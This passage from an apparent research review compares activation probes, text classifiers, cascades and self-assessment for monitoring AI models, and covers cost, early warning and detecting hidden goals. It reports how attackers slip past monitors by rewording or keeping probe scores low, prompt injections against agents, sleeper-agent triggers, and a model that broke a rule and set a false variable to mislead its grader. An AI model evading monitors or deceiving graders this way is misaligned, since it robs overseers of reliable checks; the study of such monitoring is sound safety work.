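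The cost of a text monitor also depends on whether a company rents or owns it. *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me* (Diogo, 2026) examines the bills of developers who run AI agents. An agent rereads its whole context each time a tool returns a result, and these cached tokens are the largest item on the bill, although serving them costs the provider almost nothing. A developer who rents a text monitor and calls it after every step would face the same charges, but a company that owns the monitor would not. Two companies could therefore correctly report very different costs for the same text monitor.

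### Throughput and delay

Iris Cyber Probe adds about 0.0015% to Beam's arithmetic. When Alfano and colleagues ran both on the same four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users, tokens generated per second fell by 4.8%, about 3,000 times more than the added arithmetic would account for. About 0.8 percentage points of the drop came from a slightly longer measuring period, not slower generation. The median wait rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds for the first token and from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds for a complete response.

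Part of the delay arose because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it, so that no unchecked text reached the user. The probe also shared a GPU with the model and had to wait for it to be free. A company that only wants to record alerts for later review could release tokens immediately and would probably see less delay.

Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%. Even that may not be a real loss, since throughput drifted by up to 1.4% in comparison runs without a probe. But the company now pays for five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU falls to about 80% of what it was (0.994 × 4/5). A company that wants the most output from its hardware should therefore let the probe share a GPU with the model. A separate GPU would make more sense if it could score the traffic of several copies of the model, but in the tests each copy had its own.

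Alfano and colleagues didn't measure how much GPU time the text monitors would use in the same serving system. Operation counts probably exaggerate that time. A GPU can process existing text in large blocks but has to generate new text a few tokens at a time, so a monitor that mostly reads uses less GPU time per operation than a model that mostly writes. Cunningham and colleagues report that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a text-based safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the model by about 25%.

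### Labels, new models and storage

A probe takes little compute to run but a lot to set up. Alfano and colleagues used a model to label about a million training passages, with several calls for each. If it made five calls per passage, and each used as much compute as one check by a text monitor, labelling took the compute of 5.2 million checks. That is enough to run the text monitor on about 280,000 sessions as long as those in their test set. A service with a million sessions a day would save that much compute in seven hours by using the probe instead. A company with a thousand sessions a day would need about nine months, and might have replaced the monitored model by then.

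When that happens, the company needs a new probe, because a probe works only with activations from the model it was trained on. The company can reuse its old labels, though, because they describe the text. It can run the old conversations through the new model, collect the activations and train again. For Iris Cyber Probe, this would mean processing 52,000 conversations once.

Conversations written by another model can be slightly worse for training a probe than the monitored model's own. Alfano and colleagues trained two probes on Beam's activations, one using conversations generated by DeepSeek V4.1 and the other using Beam's own. On new Beam conversations, the first probe had a rescaled partial AUROC of 0.897 and the second had 0.926. There was no loss when they used Beam's conversations to train a probe for DeepSeek.

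Changing the policy takes more work with a probe than with a text monitor. If a company decides to allow some security testing it used to forbid, it can edit a text monitor's instructions in an afternoon. With a probe, it has to relabel every passage the change affects and then retrain the probe. Alfano and colleagues hope to develop probes that accept written instructions, but Iris Cyber Probe implements one fixed policy for one model.

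The company also has to run the watched model itself, or persuade whoever runs it to install the probe. Standard serving programs aren't built to output activations while they generate text, so engineers have to add that ability first. Alfano and colleagues adapted two of these programs, SGLang and vLLM, and published instructions. They note that researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models, had built an earlier integration but had not released it openly. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes similar work on the open model Kimi K2 Thinking, which let Goodfire collect three billion activations overnight.

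Storage becomes a problem when a company wants to search old traffic for a kind of misuse it has just learned about. One Beam vector takes 10,240 bytes at two bytes per number, while the text of a token takes about four bytes. Storing a single layer's activations for a 41,000-token session would take about 420 megabytes, so a million such sessions a day would add 420 terabytes daily. A company that stores only text can recompute the activations, but for Iris Cyber Probe it would have to run every session through Beam's first 26 layers again. That removes most of the saving, so reading activations takes little compute only if the probe is already in place when the session happens.

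### The size of an equally good classifier

Comparing operation counts can overstate the savings from reading activations if the activation monitor is also weaker than the text monitor. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by testing how large a separate text classifier has to be to match a probe. They trained classifiers of several sizes from the same family of Claude models on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about building biological weapons. They trained the probes on the same kind of prompts. The harmful part of the test set included about 2,500 prompts that had got past a model's defences in earlier attacks.

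The measure is an AUROC with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. This suits a monitor that must raise few false alarms. Anthropic doesn't publish the design of its models, so the compute figures for methods that reuse activations are illustrative.

| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the watched model's | Detection |
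|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the average activation | About 0.1% | Worse than a classifier costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | About 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| Watched model's last layer, retrained | About 4% | Slightly better than a classifier costing 25% |

The moving-average probe scores each token and averages that score with the previous running score to get the new one. It classifies the prompt by the highest running score. Like a rolling mean, this keeps a short harmful passage from being diluted in a long prompt. The averaging adds no extra compute, and with it the probe goes from performing worse than the smallest classifier to outperforming one that adds 2% compute.

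At equal accuracy, this probe replaces a text classifier that uses 2% to 9% as much computation as the watched model, so it can't save more than that. The 5.9-million-fold difference in operations comes from comparing the probe with a text monitor that has 30 billion active parameters, more than this level of accuracy requires. If the probe also slowed the serving system by 4.8%, as Iris Cyber Probe did, the saving could disappear, although a small classifier would also cause some delays.

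By these estimates, monitoring with a retrained last layer takes about forty times as much compute as the probe but saves more, because it replaces a classifier with a 25% compute overhead and cuts that overhead by about 21 percentage points. It also reuses the watched model's activations for everything below the last layer. A developer who looks only for the way to read activations that takes the least compute would miss this option.

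The comparison may somewhat overstate the probes' advantage, because Cunningham and colleagues trained each small classifier on an amount of data proportional to its size, and they say longer training could have improved the small ones. The results also cover only one kind of harm and one family of models. A text classifier might need to be much larger than 2% of the watched model to match Iris Cyber Probe at finding harmful passages, since even Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, fell well short when prompted.

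### Cascades

Developers don't have to choose between a cheap monitor and an accurate one. In a cascade, a probe scores all traffic and a text monitor checks only what the probe flags. The expected cost is

cost = C₁ + f·C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the probe, C₂ the cost of the text monitor, and f the share of traffic that the probe flags. Harmful sessions are rare in ordinary use, so f is roughly the probe's false-positive rate.

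At its 5% setting, Iris Cyber Probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions. If a text monitor that uses 130% as much compute as the watched model reads only the flagged sessions, the cascade uses 0.0015% + 5.4% × 130%, or about 7%, of the watched model's compute. The test sessions were hard cases for a cyber monitor. The probe flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, which would reduce the total to about 0.7%. The text monitor accounts for nearly all of the compute in both cases, so halving the probe's false-positive rate would save far more than making the probe itself more efficient.

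The formula also explains why the best first stage depends on the compute budget. Cunningham and colleagues used a second-stage classifier as large as the watched model, so C₂ was 100%. With a total budget of 5%, a moving-average probe that uses 0.1% can pass on 4.9% of harmless prompts. A retrained last layer uses 4.25% and can pass on only 0.75%, so it needs a much stricter threshold. They found that the moving-average probe was the best first stage for budgets below 5%, even though the retrained layer is more accurate. The retrained layer generally did better with larger budgets. Both reduced compute more than tenfold compared with the full classifier, with little loss of accuracy.

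Some of these cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The two stages made partly different mistakes, so a lenient first stage removed many prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged and few that it would have correctly flagged.

The text monitor receives only the sessions that the probe flags, so it cannot catch harmful sessions that the probe misses. If the probe catches a share r₁ of harmful sessions and the text monitor confirms a share r₂ of those, the recall of the cascade is r₁·r₂. If r₁ is 94.1% and r₂ is, say, 95%, the recall is 89%. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms, which the text monitor can remove.

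These misses are also hard to measure after deployment. A developer could look for them by sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the text monitor, but the sample would have to be large. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and the probe misses 6% of harmful sessions, a million sessions contain about six misses, so the sample would need about 170,000 sessions to include one on average. An attacker who learns to keep the probe's score low also avoids the stronger text monitor, so accuracy on a fixed test set can overstate how well a cascade protects a service.

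Anthropic has built a cascade into the defences of its Claude models. Its first constitutional classifiers were text monitors trained on examples written to follow a list of permitted and forbidden topics. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, they raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. The replacement, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It makes three changes:

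- Context: the classifiers judge a response together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had exploited classifiers that saw the response alone.
- Cascade: lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to more expensive ones.
- Probes: the system combines the scores of linear probes with those of separate text classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a fortyfold reduction in compute, while a fall from 23.7% to 1% is only about twenty-fourfold. The figures differ because the fortyfold reduction is relative to a single classifier that reads the whole conversation for every exchange, which would have used more compute than the old system.

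These figures are the best evidence that a monitoring system with probes can be cheap in a large commercial service. They don't show how much of the saving comes from using activations, because any cheap first stage, including a small text classifier, reduces calls to the expensive classifier. In the earlier study, probes were better first stages than small text classifiers at every budget, with the largest advantage at the lowest budgets.

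### When the watched model judges itself

The strongest alternative to a probe is a text monitor that runs on the monitored model itself and reuses its prefix cache. Anthropic's self-assessment method, which Zhang and colleagues describe, works this way. When Claude finishes a response, its keys and values for the whole conversation are still cached, so it only has to process a short instruction and generate a verdict. In the verdict, Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

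The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that each assessment takes about ten output tokens and that the assessments add less than 2% extra computation on real traffic. The user never sees the assessment, and the software leaves it out of the rest of the conversation.

The table compares this with the other monitors on a single turn. Suppose the turn adds 2,000 tokens to a session, bringing it to 20,000, the watched model has 23 billion active parameters, and the instruction and verdict together take 40 tokens. The text monitor again has 30 billion active parameters. The table leaves out the text monitor's instructions and verdict.

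| Monitor | Operations for this turn | Share of the watched model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 20 million | 0.00002% |
| Iris Cyber Probe | 1.4 billion | 0.0015% |
| Self-assessment | 1.8 trillion | 2% |
| Separate text monitor with its own cache | 120 trillion | 130% |
| Separate text monitor without a cache | 1,200 trillion | 1,300% |

Self-assessment needs about 1,300 times as many operations as Iris Cyber Probe, but it still adds only 2% to the computation, which hardly matters to a company's budget. The probe took up 4.8% of throughput when it shared a GPU, though self-assessment may also reduce throughput by more than its operation count suggests. The large saving comes from not processing the conversation a second time with another model, and a company can get that saving from self-assessment without training a probe.

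At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text monitor had flagged. Iris Cyber Probe caught 80% of harmful sessions at about the same false-positive rate, but these results don't show which is better because the traffic and labels were different.

Self-assessment should improve as models do, because the model that holds the conversation also judges it. 凤凰网 describes a test of four model sizes in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate and the largest caught 96%. The method would therefore suit a company with a frontier model much better than one with a small model, for which a probe may be the only accurate option that uses so little compute.

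It also detects kinds of misuse that were missing from its training better than one might expect. When Anthropic removed all training examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud, recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. There is no reason to expect a probe trained only on cyber misuse to detect fraud.

Self-assessment needs a source of labels too, and training for it changes the weights of the model that customers use. Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct format, categories and priorities. Cunningham and colleagues had avoided training the main model as a classifier because this could harm the model's other abilities and would make the classifier harder to update. A probe or a retrained copy of the last layer leaves the main model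 unchanged.

Self-assessment is also weak at blocking attacks. According to 凤凰网, using it to stop attacks as they happened reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could tell which request had triggered the block and try another wording. Anthropic uses it in the background instead. Every night, software groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several serious flags go to the safety team. The delay of a few tokens after each response doesn't matter here, and neither does an occasional miss, since a persistent offender produces many conversations.

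### Cost at equal detection

A fair measure of the saving has to include the alerts that a monitor produces. For a given recall, the cost per session is roughly

cost = F/N + c + f·a

where F is the cost of setting up the monitor, N the number of sessions before it needs replacing, c the cost of running it on one session, f the false-positive rate at that recall, and a the cost of handling a false alert. If two monitors reach the same recall at the same false-positive rate, the last term cancels and the comparison comes down to setup and running costs. If they don't, the last term can easily decide the result.

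Suppose a text monitor costs one cent per session, a probe costs a hundredth of a cent, and a person spends five dollars' worth of time reviewing each false alert. The probe saves 0.99 cents per session. If its false-positive rate must be 0.2 percentage points higher than the text monitor's to reach the same recall, the extra review time cancels the saving. In a cascade, where a text monitor handles most of the probe's alerts, the average false alert costs less to review, so the probe can raise more of them before the saving is gone.

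On whole sessions at the 5% setting, Iris Cyber Probe's false-positive rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than Kimi K3's, and its recall was slightly higher. At five dollars per alert, the lower false-positive rate would save about two cents per session, twice the assumed cost of running the text monitor. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, so a company comparing the monitors' costs would learn more from testing both on more harmless sessions than from counting their operations more precisely.

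## Do activations give an earlier warning?

A probe can score every token, so it can raise an alert long before the model finishes. Few studies have checked whether a text monitor reading the same tokens at the same time would raise the alert any later. In one study that came close to this check, a trained text monitor did just as well.

"Earlier" can mean three different things:

- Before the answer: the monitor raises an alert while the model is still reading the prompt or reasoning.
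- Before the harm: the monitor raises an alert before the harmful words or action appear, perhaps partway through the answer.
- Before the written conclusion: the monitor can tell what the model will conclude before its reasoning gets there.

Text monitors can often raise an alert before the model answers, because a request such as one for help breaking into a hospital's network is enough on its own. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam, most of Iris Cyber Probe's detections came before the answer began, but a text monitor that read the same requests might have caught many of the attacks just as early. Detecting a model's conclusion before its reasoning states it would be more impressive, because the text doesn't yet contain the conclusion in plain words.

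### Measuring lead time

Lead time is how many tokens or steps earlier one monitor raises an alert than another, at equal false-positive rates. It differs from warning time, which is how long before the harm an alert comes:

lead time = t(text alert) − t(probe alert)

warning time = t(harm) − t(alert)

Suppose an agent makes a harmful tool call at token 900. A probe raises an alert at token 610, and a text monitor that runs every 200 tokens raises one at token 800. The probe's warning time before the tool call is 290 tokens, and its lead time over the text monitor is 190 tokens. If the text monitor had run at every token, it would have raised its alert at token 650. So 150 tokens of the lead time come from running the text monitor only every 200 tokens, and the other 40 come from using activations.

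A monitor that runs every k tokens is late by about k/2 tokens on average. A company can remove most of this delay by running the text monitor more often, which takes more computation. Studies that compare monitors can include the same delay. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage, ran its separate text monitors on only every fourth step of one set of agent tasks to save money, while the probes covered every step. That schedule alone would delay a text monitor's alerts by one and a half steps on average. The study also compares the monitors on the same steps, so the schedule does not affect that comparison of detection rates.

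A measurement of lead time needs at least three controls:

- Same prefix: at each point, the text monitor reads exactly the text that the watched model has processed so far.
- Prompt only: a third monitor reads the prompt and nothing else. If it flags the same sessions, the probe may have learned which prompts lead to trouble and nothing about what the model is doing now.
- Equal false-positive rates: a monitor can always raise alerts earlier if its developer lowers the threshold.

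The false-positive rate has to apply to whole sessions. If each check has a false-positive rate p and a harmless session has n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a 5% rate and ten checks, which produce a false alert in 40% of harmless sessions. Neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so the checks are not independent and the real increase is smaller. Still, to keep the same rate per session, a text monitor that runs at every token needs a higher threshold than one that runs every 200 tokens, and the higher threshold may delay some of its alerts. The figure of 650 in the example is for a monitor whose threshold the developer has already adjusted this way.

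The monitors can also differ in training. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of training from that of the activations. It probes an agent at the last token of its input, before the agent writes anything, to predict whether the next reply will leak a secret. It also scores the same calls with a prompted text monitor and a word-based classifier, and trains the classifier on the same labels as the probe.

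Lead time is also undefined when one of the monitors never raises an alert. A monitor that flags only the most obvious harmful sessions may flag them early, so its average lead time can look better than that of a more useful monitor. Developers can avoid this by reporting the share of all harmful sessions that each monitor flags by a given deadline, such as 100 tokens before the harmful action.

### Will the answer be safe?

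Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to open models that reason before they answer. Further training on mathematics and science had weakened these models' safety training, so they sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The researchers tried to predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether a model would comply. Reading the reasoning was an unreliable way to predict this, since a model might write that drug smuggling is illegal and then explain how to do it.

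The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the end of a sentence of reasoning, compressed to 50 numbers. The text monitors included prompted GPT models, a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier, and classifiers built to recognise harmful text. Chan and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives results on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, with the complete reasoning. The score treats safe answers as the cases to find, so it measures how well a monitor predicts refusals. The second measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds.

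| Watched model | F1, probe | F1, best text monitor | Area, probe | Area, best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69 | 52 | 73 | 59 |
| s1.1-14B | 55 | 47 | 59 | 58 |
| s1.1-32B | 75 | 67 | 83 | 77 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56 | 44 | 53 | 53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58 | 52 | 54 | 61 |

The probe has the highest F1 for every model, but across all thresholds it clearly leads for only two of the five, so some of its F1 advantage may come from better-placed thresholds. The only text monitor fine-tuned on the same labels as the probe was ModernBERT, a small model. People did no better than the probe. On a subset of 60 cases, people who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as length.

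Chan and colleagues then applied the probe partway through the reasoning of s1.1-7B. Its F1 for predicting the final answer rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. They suggest that a developer would need about half of the reasoning to make a reliable prediction. A probe trained only on complete reasoning predicted distant outcomes better than probes trained to predict them, which may mean that later reasoning often elaborates on a choice the model has already made.

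The probe's starting value was 50, compared with about 27 for random guessing, so nearly half of its eventual improvement over guessing was available from the prompt alone. A text classifier trained on prompts might have made the same gain, but Chan and colleagues didn't test one, and they didn't give any text monitor the partial reasoning. Their results show that a probe can predict refusal or compliance early, but not whether it does so earlier than a text monitor, or by how much. All the prompts were harmful, so we don't know how often such a probe would raise false alerts on ordinary requests.

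Other studies of early prediction also lack a comparison with a classifier that reads the same text. *ForeSight* (2026) predicts whether a response will be harmful from activations just after the first generated token, when nearly all the available text is the prompt. It reports an improvement over other ways of reading activations. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. After eight tokens of reasoning, a linear probe had an AUROC above 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a combination of the model's uncertainty about the next token and the length of the text so far. Neither of those inputs shows how hard the question is, so a classifier that read the question might have scored much closer to the probe.

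### The answer before the reasoning reaches it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether a model's final answer is readable before its reasoning states one. They used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions with four options, and cut the reasoning off at many points. At each point they tried three methods:

- An attention probe predicted the final answer from the activations so far.
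- Forced answering told the watched model to stop reasoning and choose an option immediately.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and either named the answer it indicated or replied that it didn't yet indicate one.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering were far more accurate than the text monitor early in the reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at every step. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. The two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and by 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

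The type of probe was critical. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, and only probes that pooled information from many tokens worked.

This is good evidence that a model can have an answer well before it writes one, but weaker evidence that a monitor needs activations to find out. The text monitor was asked to report what the reasoning had indicated and was discouraged from working out the answer itself. On easy questions, a text monitor that was free to guess could predict the watched model's answers well from the question alone. If the watched model and the monitor each get 90% of the questions right, they must choose the same option at least 80% of the time. Forced answering also works without reading activations, though it requires access to the watched model and some extra computation.

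On harder tasks, models often haven't worked out the answer early on, so a probe can't detect it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B was forced to stop reasoning at different points and answer school mathematics problems. It was right 1.5% of the time from the question alone, 2% after one step of reasoning, 27% after three, and 56% after completing its reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used tasks such as deciding whether a count is odd or even. Probe accuracy stayed near 50% until the model reached the last item, then exceeded 90%. The study did find rough early signals of the answer, which it attributes to pattern matching.

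Even a successful early probe may be detecting the word the model is about to write, which its activations must already encode, rather than a conclusion the model has reached. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tests for this difference using puzzles in which the model considers several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. Another probe, trained on the same activations to identify the final answer, was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the final answer rose only as the model was about to write it, from 18% sixteen tokens before to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

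A monitor could make a similar mistake when an agent mentions a harmful command in its reasoning only to reject it. Han and colleagues also found the opposite result on MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B, where a more flexible probe read the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate. They changed the model, task and probe together, so they can't tell which change reversed the result.

Models may choose what to do earlier than they settle on answers to hard problems. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe on a model's activations to predict whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning. When they shifted the activations along the probe's direction, the model changed its choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. This suggests that the direction influences the choice. However,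 a text monitor might make the same prediction from the prompt, since a request for tomorrow's weather already implies that the model will look it up.

### Warnings before a failure or an action

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a failure with a clear starting point, in which a language model falls into a loop and repeats the same text until it runs out of space. The first token of the loop is called the onset, and an alert is a warning only if it comes before the onset.

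Each probe's threshold allowed at most 5% of healthy validation responses to trigger an alert. On Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probes gave an alert before most of the loops they detected began, and the median first alert came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset. On Mistral-7B, the median alert came after the onset.

AUROC didn't reveal these differences. In Apertus, it was above 0.96 for probes at every layer, yet the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the onset as the probe at the worst. A response can get a high overall score from a single token deep inside the loop, so a probe that only recognises repetition looks as good as one that predicts it. Even response length gives an almost perfect AUROC, because every looping response runs to the limit, but by then it is too late for a warning.

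De Negri and colleagues also compared the probes with random alerts set to the same false-positive rate. Even random alerts will often precede the loops if loops tend to start late in a response. The probes did better than the random alerts on all three models. On Apertus and Llama, the probes also flagged a share of tokens 1.4 to 3 times as high in the last 256 tokens before the loop began as they did further back, which suggests that they detected signs of the approaching loop. Six simple rules based on the text or the model's confidence did little better than random alerts. None of these rules was a trained text monitor, though, so it is unknown how much earlier the probes would warn than a good text monitor.

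Monitors for agents usually need to predict actions. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) studies agents that encounter an attack, such as instructions planted in a web page. Probes trained to distinguish attacked sessions from clean ones mostly detected the attack, not whether the agent would go along with it. When retrained to detect whether the agent would go along, the probes could predict the action before it happened, but a competent text monitor trained for the same task did equally well.

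A signal before the action may also be too weak to use. Gao probed an agent after it had read planted instructions and before it responded, then ran each case ten times to see whether the agent would obey. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow false alerts in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two other monitors, one using activations alone and one combining them with text, produced false alerts in 19% to 20% of test cases at thresholds meant to allow 10%.

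Early warning is possible without activations. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains a monitor on records of what agents did and whether they eventually failed. With thresholds set for 10% false alerts, it warned earlier on average than every baseline on all four benchmarks. Its developers can choose how far ahead it predicts failures, but getting earlier alerts means catching fewer failures.

### Alerts while the model writes

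In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent probe with 20 million parameters that scores each token of a response and can stop the response at the first harmful token. They compared the probe with text classifiers that checked the response ten tokens at a time. The table gives F1 for two sets of prompts. A response counts as flagged if any part of it triggers an alert.

| Monitor | WildGuard | S-Eval |
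|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3, as released | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| ShieldGemma2, as released | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LlamaGuard3, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ShieldGemma2, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Kelp | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Kelp scores far higher than the large text classifiers as released, but most of the gap disappears after those classifiers are fine-tuned on the same data. A fine-tuned LlamaGuard3 scores higher than Kelp on WildGuard. These scores also don't depend on when the alert came, so a monitor that flags the last sentence of a harmful response gets the same credit as one that flags the first.

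Kelp's training discourages very early alerts. Li and colleagues had one label per response, so they trained the probe to treat the first ten tokens as harmless and the last ten according to the label, and penalised sudden changes in the score. They justify treating the first ten as harmless by reporting that the first harmful word fell within those positions in only 1.25% of samples. In one response about a cyberattack, the score stayed below 0.5 during an opening disclaimer, rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the text began to outline an experiment, and passed 0.9 when it reached technical steps. The middle stage is arguably a short warning, but Kelp mainly learns to recognise harmful text as it arrives.

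In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations, using labels from a language model with web search. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected 65% of the invented items at a false-positive rate of 10%. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, detected 39%.

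These alerts come at the same time as the mistake, since in a phrase such as "born in 2002" the error may be only in the last digits. Another of their experiments suggests that the signal is mostly available from the text. They ran one model's answers through a second model and probed the second model's activations. AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probed model had written the answers itself. So a separate monitor with only the text could raise nearly the same alerts if it also scored every token.

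### When Iris Cyber Probe raises its first alert

Alfano and colleagues report when Iris Cyber Probe first raised an alert in each of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, at the 5% setting:

| First alert | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful passage | 279 | 10% |
| Within the first harmful passage | 1,586 | 56% |
| After the first harmful passage | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

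The probe had flagged 66% of harmful sessions by the end of the first harmful passage, and 94% by the end of the session. The 795 later alerts may still be useful, because harmful sessions averaged about nine harmful passages, so there was often more harmful content to stop.

An alert within the first harmful passage can still come before any damage, because the passage may be the user's request, or may include the reasoning that leads to a command as well as the command itself. The labels don't mark the token where the harm became apparent, so we can't say how many of the 1,586 alerts came before an action.

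The 279 earliest alerts have three possible explanations. First, some are probably false alarms that happened to come before real harm. The probe flagged 5.4% of wholly harmless sessions. If the opening part of a harmful session were as likely to trigger an alert, we would expect about 154 false alarms. The opening part is usually shorter than a whole session, which would lower that number, but it may look more suspicious than ordinary work, which would raise it.

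Other flags may seem early only because the labelling model missed harm that had already begun. Alfano and colleagues' inspection of flagged passages in harmful sessions points to this. A text monitor could also have detected harm that was already in the text.

The rest may be prediction. To test this, a developer could use a test environment to restart a session many times from the point of the alert and count how often harm follows. If harm follows in 60% of these runs, but in only 10% of runs from similar points without an alert, the alert predicts harm. Reviewers who don't know where the alert fell could check the earlier passages for missed harm.

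Alfano and colleagues don't give the same timing breakdown for the text monitors, so Iris Cyber Probe's lead over them is unknown. In their main test, the text monitors scored each passage only once it was complete, while the probe could raise an alert partway through. Part of any lead would therefore come from this difference in schedule.

### What an early alert is worth

An earlier alert helps only if something can act on it in the time gained. Suppose the agent in the first example writes 50 tokens per second. The probe's alert comes 5.8 seconds before the harmful call, compared with 5 seconds for the text monitor that runs at every token and 2 seconds for the one that runs every 200 tokens. All three alerts are early enough for an automatic block that takes a tenth of a second, but too late for a person who needs five minutes, unless the software pauses the agent. If a second model takes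 three seconds to review the session, the first two alerts leave enough time and the third does not. The 40 tokens of extra warning that come from activations amount to 0.8 seconds, which changes none of these outcomes.

Software can hold each tool call until a monitor approves it, so an alert at token 900 is early enough. Text that appears on a user's screen as the model writes it is harder to hold back, but a company can delay it too. When Li and colleagues replaced flagged responses with a refusal, the share of harmful responses fell from 16.5% to 3.1% with a single decision at the last token, and to 2.0% when any token could trigger the replacement. A check before delivery was therefore enough for most of the benefit. An alert during writing is worth much more to a company that shows text immediately, because it can't use the check at the end.

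Stopping early can also discard correct answers when the alert is wrong. Obeso and colleagues let their probe halt an answer and replace it with "I don't know." The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing invented facts meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider this impractical.

Early signals can also save computation. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux once the probe was 95% confident of the answer, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. A company could similarly avoid generating the rest of a long response by stopping early a session it would have blocked anyway, even if a later alert would have prevented the same harm.

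## Do activations show what the model leaves unsaid?

Activations can reveal some things that a model computes but doesn't write, such as whether its answer is false or whether a request looks like a test. In one experiment, a probe distinguished lies from honest denials of the same thing. But across a wider set of models with hidden goals, probing worked about as well as asking the model whether it had told the truth and checking how likely it was to reply "no".

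Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for a task prohibited macros, which are named shortcuts for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True" in its script. A tool that translates activations into sentences produced text about misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. A text monitor could have caught the broken rule and the false variable, but the text alone would not have shown whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

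The text and the weights together determine a model's activations, so a text monitor has to work out how that particular model processes the text, and sometimes it can't. In an example from *Telling FIBS*, two fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B both deny having the same hidden goal, but one of them has it and is lying. A text monitor that sees only the denial has to guess whether it is a lie, however capable the monitor is. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

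The transcript is enough to catch many false statements, such as an agent's report that its code passed every test when a tool result a few lines earlier shows a failure. *Telling FIBS* calls this a contextual falsehood. It calls a falsehood introspective if the transcript alone can't settle what the model believes. These are the cases where activations could show what the model believes and a text monitor can't.

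### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tried to detect hidden intentions in "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

The probe needed only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

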